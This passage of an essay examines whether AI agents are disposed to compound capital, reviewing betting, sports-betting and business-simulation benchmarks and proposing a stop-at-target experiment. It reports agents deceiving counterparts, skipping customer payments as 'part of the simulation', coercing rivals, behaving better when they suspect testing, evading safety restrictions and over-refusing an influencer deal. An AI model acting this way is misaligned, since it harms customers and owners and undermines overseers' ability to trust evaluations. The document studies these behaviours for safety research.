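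| How the stake was set | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---:|
| The game set it at $70 | 2% |
| The model chose once, up to $70, and kept it | 5% |
| The model chose again each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model chose again each round, up to $100 | 80% |

With a fixed stake, the model usually stopped after its first loss, but when it could change its stake it played about 16 rounds. The rules may explain some of this difference, because a player who has lost $70 of $100 can't afford the same bet again. That explanation works less well for the games where the model chose the fixed stake itself, because it could have picked a small one.

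Lee and colleagues also compared two kinds of instruction in a different betting game, again with losing odds. Telling the models to maximise their reward left the bankruptcy rate almost unchanged, near 19%, while asking them to set their own profit goal raised it to about 36%. Risky behaviour therefore can't be assumed to come from an instruction to make money.

Some behaviour that looks like compulsive gambling makes sense if the player has a target. Suppose someone with $100 is determined to reach $200 on the slot machine. Betting $5 at a time gives about an 11% chance of getting there before going broke, because the player makes many bets and each loses money on average. The chance rises to about 45% if the player always bets just enough to reach $200 with one win, or everything if that isn't enough. This means betting $50 first and, after a loss, the remaining $50.

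So a player with a fixed goal can have reason to raise the share at stake after a loss. The error is choosing such a goal on a losing machine. But Lee and colleagues also observed that the model raised its target during play in almost half of the games with a self-set goal. The same reasoning doesn't excuse this, because a player who keeps moving the target has no point at which to stop and keep the money.

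On two of the models, the researchers could also change the internal calculations directly. They compared a model's internal state in rounds when it bet boldly with rounds when it bet cautiously. Using the difference to push the model towards boldness raised the share of its balance that it bet, and removing the same component lowered it. This shows that an internal pattern affects how much the models bet, but not that they have a lasting wish to gamble.

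The six models were small or dated by late 2026, and some of the prompts left out the odds. The results may not apply to newer models or to an agent that knows the odds.

People, too, can go bust even when they know the odds. Haghani and Dewey's *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) describes a game in which people bet on a coin they knew would land heads 60% of the time. The Kelly stake on that coin is 20% of the player's money per flip, but many players bet badly enough that 28% of them went bust. Many had formal training in finance, but hardly any knew the Kelly formula. Unlike the slot machine the models played, the coin was worth betting on, so the players only needed to bet less.

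### A season of football bets

Language models have learned the Kelly formula, but they don't always use it. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had five models bet on England's Premier League throughout the 2023–24 season. The models had decades of past results, could write programs to predict matches, and received new data after each day of games. Their reward was the change in the logarithm of their money, so maximising it meant following Kelly's strategy.

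| Model | Average return over five runs | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made money, and six lost everything. The rules required at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays but allowed bets of a penny. An agent that bet one penny per matchday would have risked £1.20 of its £220 and beaten every model's average. One GPT-5.4 agent worked out that it couldn't outperform the bookmakers and switched to penny bets partway through the season.

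The main problem was poor prediction. A Kelly bettor's money grows only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than those behind the bookmakers' odds, and none of the five models' probabilities were. The bookmakers also built in a margin of about 5.3%, so even a forecaster as accurate as they were would have lost money.

Small stakes limited GPT-5.4's loss to 7.9% over an average of 115 bets. Its probabilities were worse than the market's by 0.016 per bet on a logarithmic scale, so full Kelly bets based on them would have lost about 1.6% of its money per bet, even at fair odds. Over 115 bets, that compounds to a loss of about 84%.

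Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking while reasoning. But in seven runs the agent wrote a program to calculate Kelly stakes and never used it when placing bets, and in another nine it had no sound method of choosing stakes. One Kimi K2.5 agent wrote a correct function for betting a quarter of the Kelly amount, but because of repeated formatting errors, its betting program never called the function. The agent ended up accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. Someone who saw only the final balance couldn't tell whether the agent had made that bet by accident or because it favored enormous risks.

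KellyBench also has a leakage problem, since the season had ended before Grady and colleagues trained or tested anything on it. One GPT-5.4 agent noted in its reasoning that it knew the score of a match, but it still followed its prediction program, as the rules required. The models lost heavily, which suggests that they made little use of such memories and means that memory can't explain their failure to choose sensible stakes.

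Grady and colleagues found that agents which kept updating their methods lost 11.1% on average, while those that never updated them lost 70.0%. Updating probably helped, but stronger models were also more likely to do it. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a run of losses. Cutting stakes makes sense when losses show the agent has overestimated its edge, and it is almost the opposite of what the slot-machine players did.

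### Loans, staff and bankruptcy

A business can take the same kind of risk by borrowing or hiring. In FoodTruck Bench, agents run a simulated food truck for 30 days, starting with $2,000. The news site AI-Radar reports that only four of 12 models avoided bankruptcy, although one made a profit of $49,000. Every model that took out a loan failed.

That doesn't show that the loans caused the failures. A business that is already running out of money has more reason to borrow, and most of the models failed anyway. If only three models, chosen at random, had borrowed, there would have been a 25% chance that all three were among the eight that failed. A loan could also have made sense for a truck that sold out every day and needed more stock, if the extra profit covered the interest.

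Staff costs can ruin a business in the same way, because wages are due whether or not there are sales. Zhipu's GLM-5 lasted 28 days in the food-truck test and took in $11,965, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. But AI-Radar reports that it spent 67% of that revenue on staff, which left about $140 a day for food and everything else. It had correctly identified each of its problems but didn't act on them.

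*YC-Bench* (2026) tests growth over a longer period by having agents run a simulated start-up for a year, choosing contracts and managing employees while the payroll grows. According to its summary, each of the 12 models had three attempts, and only three models increased their starting capital. Dishonest clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies, so many companies failed because they accepted bad work rather than because they expanded too quickly. The agents again had trouble acting on their own conclusions. One wrote a correct rule and immediately ignored it, and another accepted work from a client on its own blacklist.

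Some newer models grew their money much more successfully when they could open several online shops. In *E-Commerce Bench*, most of the leading models ended with several times their starting 100,000 yuan on average. The table shows results for five of them, each run five times. Bad spending is the benchmark's own measure of wasted money.

| Model | Average final assets, yuan | Bankrupt runs | Bad spending |
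|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431,000 | 0 of 5 | 18.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805,000 | 0 of 5 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 702,000 | 2 of 5 | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259,000 | 0 of 5 | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258,000 | 2 of 5 | 15.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol wasted the largest share of its spending but finished with the most money. An agent that tries many products and advertisements will waste money on some of them, but large enough successes can cover the loss. Opus 4.7 wasted almost nothing but earned less than a fifth as much. It may have been too careful, but it may also have been worse at finding good products.

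Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 have almost the same average, but two of Opus 4.6's five businesses went bankrupt. If those two count as zero, the other three must have averaged about 430,000 yuan. An investor who could back hundreds of such businesses might not care which model ran them, but someone with a single business and no money to start another would be better off with Opus 4.7.

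## Can these studies show a disposition to compound?

None of the studies described so far tested whether an agent told to earn a set sum and then stop would do so. Such a test could distinguish an obedient agent from one with a disposition to compound, because the two differ only once the owner has enough money. In most of the studies, the goal was to make as much money as possible, which both kinds of agent would pursue.

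### What an observer would need to see

A convincing case that an agent is disposed to compound would need evidence that it enlarges its capital in unrelated settings, such as a shop, a trading account and a sports club's treasury. It would also need evidence that the agent continues after its instructions stop calling for growth, and that it continues even when this harms something else it has been instructed to protect.

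An agent that keeps seeking profit shows little about its disposition if every prompt asked for profit. One that makes more than it was asked to may have miscounted, or guessed that the owner would welcome a larger reserve. These explanations are less plausible when seeking more money conflicts with what the owner asked for. Suppose a club asks its treasurer to raise $2,000 for a deposit on a hall and keep the money ready for the landlord. A treasurer who raises the $2,000 and then spends it on raffle prizes, hoping to raise more, has put growth ahead of the club's wishes, even if the raffle does well.

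### The instruction

Where researchers varied the instruction, obedience explains much of what the agents did. The trading agents in Barton and colleagues' study and in Wang's adjusted their risk when told to. In Regmi and Pudasaini's experiment, the simulated townspeople who received a windfall left nearly all of it unspent.

Some prompts also gave agents a reason to want money that had nothing to do with growth. *Andon Labs*, a web page on the company's role in Anthropic's safety reports, describes the prompt for Claude Mythos Preview's games in Vending-Bench Arena, which included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents after a year. An agent that gathers money under this threat may be following orders or trying to stay in operation. Running the same games without the threat would help distinguish between these explanations.

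Obedience explains the results of Lee and colleagues' betting experiments less well, because models that set their own profit goals often raised them during play. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether a model stops once it reaches its goal. But the bets lost money on average, and a model that keeps raising its profit goal doesn't necessarily tend to build capital.

### Limits set by the harness

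An agent can show a disposition to expand only if the software and rules around it allow expansion. An agent running a single vending machine soon has all the stock it can use. The agent in Project Vend couldn't pay for anything without a human, and Anthropic thinks it probably struggled at first because it lacked the right tools. In these settings, a model inclined to expand would look much like one inclined to keep the business small.

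A harness can also make an agent appear disposed to compound. If the prompt gives a trading agent a rule for sizing bets, the agent can compound its gains by following that rule, even if it has no tendency to seek growth elsewhere.

Andon Labs' radio stations gave agents more freedom. In a 2026 talk, Petersson said the agents choose what to broadcast and are supposed to make money. One station sold an advertising slot for $250. According to its accounts, the station run by Claude Opus 4.8 spent its income almost immediately, including on new songs.

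Petersson sees this as poor long-term investing. Buying songs could still count as reinvestment if the agent expected them to attract listeners and then advertisers, and the station ended up with roughly 60% of the four stations' combined listeners. The accounts don't show an agent building up capital for a larger purchase. That is weak evidence against a strong disposition to accumulate, because it comes from one station over less than six weeks.

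### Does the agent think it is playing a game?

Claude Fable 5 gave the clearest sign that being in a simulation can change what an agent does. Andon Labs reports that, while deciding whether to pay a customer, the model wrote that it could skip the payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If that reasoning guided its behaviour, it might pay a real customer.

Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make an agent behave better. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8's awareness of the simulation sometimes led it to consider what punishments the software might contain. In one case, it decided not to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". An agent may well believe both that nobody can be hurt, which gives it less reason to behave well, and that an examiner is watching, which gives it more.

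Anthropic tested part of this by suppressing internal patterns in Opus 4.8 that track the model's awareness of being evaluated. Misbehaviour rose moderately, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Opus 4.8*. So this model probably behaves somewhat better in tests than it would if it did not suspect it was being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the safety report published with the model, describes evaluation awareness as having a modest effect on behaviour.

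When an agent can tell that the business is fake, both accumulation and restraint are hard to interpret. The problem is worse for compounding than for honesty, because money in a game is just the score. Buying every street in Monopoly shows that a player understands the rules, and isn't evidence that they are greedy. Mowshowitz says that he would maximise profits if put in Vending-Bench, and that an agent's refusal to lie there could itself be a reaction to being tested.

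More realistic simulations help only partly. Opus 4.8 easily distinguished Anthropic's synthetic sessions from records of real use, though it had more trouble when the sessions ran in a copy of a real coding environment. Anthropic called the result concerning because it had worked harder to make these sessions realistic than developers do for most other tests.

Real businesses don't have this problem, but each produces only one history. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs and lost about $6,000 before fixed costs. GPT-5.5 then took over and seemed to do better, but the two faced different conditions because Gemini had run the café during the publicity around its opening.

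As a compromise, Petersson proposes copying the full history of a real business at a chosen moment and continuing from there in simulation, as many times as needed. His team tried this with a listener's request for a song associated with Nazi marches, running 25 trials per model. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Playing it zero times in 25 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

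The copied agents showed much less sign of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns. A few turns are enough to test how an agent responds to one request. Testing for compounding takes weeks or months of simulated trading, which gives the agent many more chances to notice that its customers aren't real. The method therefore works best for single decisions, such as what an agent does on the day it reaches its target.

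### Playing the part of a trader

Language models learn from a lot of writing about business, some of it about ruthless people. Prompts then give them a role. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent is named Charles Paxton, and the Project Vend prompt that Anthropic published begins by telling the agent that it owns a vending machine. An agent may write about locking a rival into dependence because an ambitious owner in a business story would.

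This explanation fits the cases in which agents talked about their businesses in much grander terms than the businesses justified. The chief-executive agent talked like a tycoon and expected imaginary gym memberships to transform its business, but it did not understand the accounts. If the role matters most, the same model should become cautious when the prompt tells it to act as a charity's bookkeeper.

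The role explanation accounts less well for differences between models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 came out six weeks apart and were presumably trained on much the same business writing. But Opus 4.7 invented quotes and dictated a rival's prices, and Andon Labs found neither habit in Opus 4.8. Later training must have changed something, possibly which characters the model tends to play. In that case the role explanation could still hold, but it would also have to explain how training selected the character.

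A role that a model adopts whenever it handles money would also be a disposition for practical purposes. If an agent keeps reinvesting money meant for the rent, its owner has the same problem whether or not the agent is playing a role. The difference matters mainly for fixing the problem, because changing a few words in the prompt might remove a role, while a tendency that persists however the prompt is worded would probably need retraining.

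### Too little skill to show it

An agent may be disposed to expand a business but fail to do so. When Andon Labs asked the café's agent to justify the opening hours, it looked at past sales and concluded that the current hours were best because the café sold nothing outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times. An agent that reasons this way won't discover whether longer hours would make more money, even if it is disposed to grow the business.

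The same agent refused to give an influencer something free in return for promotion to a claimed 17,000 followers. Petersson thought the offer might have been a good investment, and he suspects that training against manipulation made the model too wary. Someone looking only at the accounts would see that the café didn't spend on marketing and might conclude that its manager lacked ambition.

### Why the score can't separate motive from skill

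Final wealth depends on how much an agent reinvests and how well its investments do. Many combinations of the two give the same total. In this invented example, three agents start with $500 of productive capital and run for a year. Any profit they don't reinvest sits in the bank.

| Share of profit reinvested | Daily return on capital | Wealth after 365 days |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.50% | about $3,100 |
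| 25% | 0.91% | about $3,100 |
| 0% | 1.42% | about $3,100 |

The agent that reinvested everything ended with no more money than the one that reinvested nothing, because it earned about a third as much on its capital. Someone who knows only the final balances can't tell which agent is which. They would also need to know what each agent could have bought and what it expected to earn.

By the same reasoning, a low score doesn't necessarily show modest ambition. Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2 at every level of reasoning effort, so one unlucky setting can't explain its low score. Yet in the Arena, Fable 5 was the model that planned to control a competitor's supplies, which would be odd for a model with modest ambition.

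A standard bias test shows the same problem outside business. Accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell from 88% in an earlier Claude model to 72% in Opus 4.8. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that when Opus 4.8 got one wrong, it almost always replied that the answer couldn't be determined, even when the text stated it plainly. These replies suggest that the model is reluctant to answer, so the lower score may not mean it understands less.

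### Evidence for something more than obedience

Claude Opus 5's move into wholesaling is the best candidate for excess. Vending Times (2026) describes it as one of several strategies beyond the agent's assigned retail operation, and Opus 5 also planned a second machine. But the prompt asked for the highest possible balance by whatever means, and both moves served that goal. Opus 5 went beyond its assigned methods, but nobody tested whether it would try to earn more than an assigned amount.

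Opus 4.8 also showed that it understood how capital can give power over others. When a rival undercut an agreed price, Opus 4.8 threatened a price war and wrote that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves", so the rival would run out of money first. An agent that knows this has a reason to build reserves for almost any goal, even one unrelated to money. However, the message doesn't show that Opus 4.8 had saved its money to gain this power.

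Consistent differences between models given the same prompt, tools and starting sum are harder to dismiss, because they must come from the models. Qwen bet heavily in both of Alpha Arena's markets, which is some evidence that the tendency persists.

What persisted is less clear, since Qwen's high stated confidence could also explain its large bets. Similarly, Opus 4.7 may have ignored refund requests because it valued growth, or because it took "whatever it takes" more literally than GPT-5.5 did, even though both had the same prompt.

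The pattern also changes from one version to the next. Opus 4.7 controlled a rival's prices, Opus 4.8 did not, and Opus 5 tried to. Any such tendency therefore belongs to particular versions, not to Claude models or language models in general.

Outside business, there is little evidence that models pursue goals of their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety or network restrictions. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked, and Anthropic says they were aimed at finishing the user's task. This is evidence against the model gathering resources wherever it can. But monitoring detects broken rules, and an agent that reinvested money without being asked might not break any.

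### Testing on money and training on money

All the scores in Vending-Bench and the trading contests come from models that had already been trained. An agent may learn from its own notes during a run, but a high balance doesn't change the model as a reward in training would, and the next run starts afresh.

If every training task rewards the largest balance, stopping early never earns more than continuing. An obedient model and an acquisitive one then earn the same rewards, so the training doesn't favour obedience. Adding tasks in which the owner wants only a fixed sum, and penalising the model for exceeding it, would make the two earn different rewards.

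In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's training included business skills and dealing with adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour, and removed it for Opus 4.8, a change that *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* also reports. Anthropic gives the removal as a reason for Opus 4.8's poor results in Vending-Bench 2. Petersson said that his team had first suspected a fault in the benchmark.

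This is useful evidence that training for business can spread unintended habits, but it doesn't show that such training produces a wish for more capital. The passage describes what the training covered but not whether profit was the reward, and the side effect it names is dishonesty. Other things also changed between the two models, so the fall in earnings doesn't cleanly measure what the business training had added.

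Mowshowitz suspects that removing the training is also why Opus 4.8 is easier to fool with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A model with little practice against dishonest counterparts could plausibly be worse at spotting a fake wholesaler or a hidden command. Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business ability without the misconduct.

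### A better experiment

A more decisive test would make investing so simple that skill hardly matters, and then vary what the owner wants. Suppose the agent manages an account with $500. In each round, it can invest any share of the money, with no upper limit on the amount. The investment is equally likely to double or halve in value, and the agent knows these odds.

The Kelly fraction is one half here. An agent that stakes it has a log growth of

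½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.75 = 0.059,

or about 6% a round. An agent that wants the highest expected balance should stake everything. The exact stake therefore says something about the agent's attitude to risk, while the decision to keep investing bears on its attitude to growth.

After each round, there is a 1% chance that the run ends. The agent can expect about 100 more rounds however long the run has lasted, so if it stops investing, an approaching deadline can't be the reason.

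Each run would use one of three prompts:

- The neutral prompt asks the agent to keep accurate records and pay the bills, and mentions that the investment is available.
- The satisficing prompt, which asks for enough and no more, tells it to earn $2,000 and then stop. From then on, the owner wants the whole balance available at any moment, and invested money is locked up until the round ends.
- The maximising prompt asks for as much money as possible.

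An agent that stakes half its money would take about 30 rounds on average to earn the $2,000, and about three-quarters of runs would last long enough. If the agent then continued for another 100 rounds, its typical balance would grow about 360-fold. An agent with even a moderate disposition to compound should find it hard to stop at $2,000, even though continuing would keep the owner's money locked up.

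Some agents may go past the target because they are bad at stopping. Harnesses often prompt an agent to continue whenever it falls silent, as Vending-Bench did with an agent that had declared its business closed. The experiment therefore needs a clear way for the agent to finish and a comparison task that doesn't involve money, such as labelling 2,000 photographs and then stopping.

The agent should also be able to leave a standing order to invest a fixed share each round, so that the result doesn't depend on whether it loses its notes or formats a command badly. Before the run, the researchers could ask what stake it would recommend to someone else, then compare that answer with what it stakes itself. This would reveal any gap like the one in KellyBench, where agents often discussed the right formula and then failed to use it.

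| Explanation | Neutral prompt | Earn $2,000, then stop | Maximising prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Leaves the money alone | Stops at the target | Stakes half or more |
| Compounding disposition | Invests unasked | Goes past the target and locks up the owner's money | Stakes half or more |
| Playing a trader | Invests when cast as a trader, not as a bookkeeper | Goes past the target only as a trader | Stakes more as a trader |
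| Treating it as a game | Invests more in an obvious simulation | Goes past the target mainly in an obvious simulation | Stakes more in an obvious simulation |
| Trouble stopping | Leaves the money alone | Goes past the target with photographs too | Stakes half or more |
| Lack of skill | Invests erratically, if at all | Miscounts or misses the target | Stakes far less than it recommends to others |

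Most existing studies use the maximising prompt, which is the least informative of the three. It tests whether an agent can invest, but can't show whether the agent is disposed to invest or is only obeying the prompt. The satisficing prompt is the best of the three for telling these apart. A little investing under the neutral prompt would be ambiguous, since many owners would be pleased to see idle money earn something.

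Researchers would test the trader explanation by repeating each condition with the agent cast as a trader and as a bookkeeper. They would test the game explanation by comparing an obvious simulation with copies of a real business's history, made on the day the business reached its target.

Five runs wouldn't be enough, because an agent that went past the target a quarter of the time would have a 24% chance of never doing so in five runs. If it went past the target in 25% of the money runs and 5% of the photograph runs, about 50 completed runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 65 money runs would have to be started, since a quarter of them would end too early. This is far fewer than the several hundred runs needed to separate some neighbouring models on Vending-Bench, because whether an agent stopped varies less than how much it earned.

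A positive result would still cover only one kind of investment. To establish persistence, researchers would have to find the same behaviour in a shop, where growth means buying inventory, and in a treasury, where the agent's main job is something other than making money. The evidence would be especially convincing if the model that went furthest past the target in one setting also did so in the others.

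The same test could show the effect of training a model to make money. Researchers would take three copies of one model and give the first no business training. They would train the other two on the same business tasks, rewarding the second for its final balance and the third for doing what the owner asked, including stopping. If only the second copy went past $2,000, rewarding the balance would be the likely cause. If the second and third both did, practice at business would be the better explanation. If all three did, the tendency was there before the business training.
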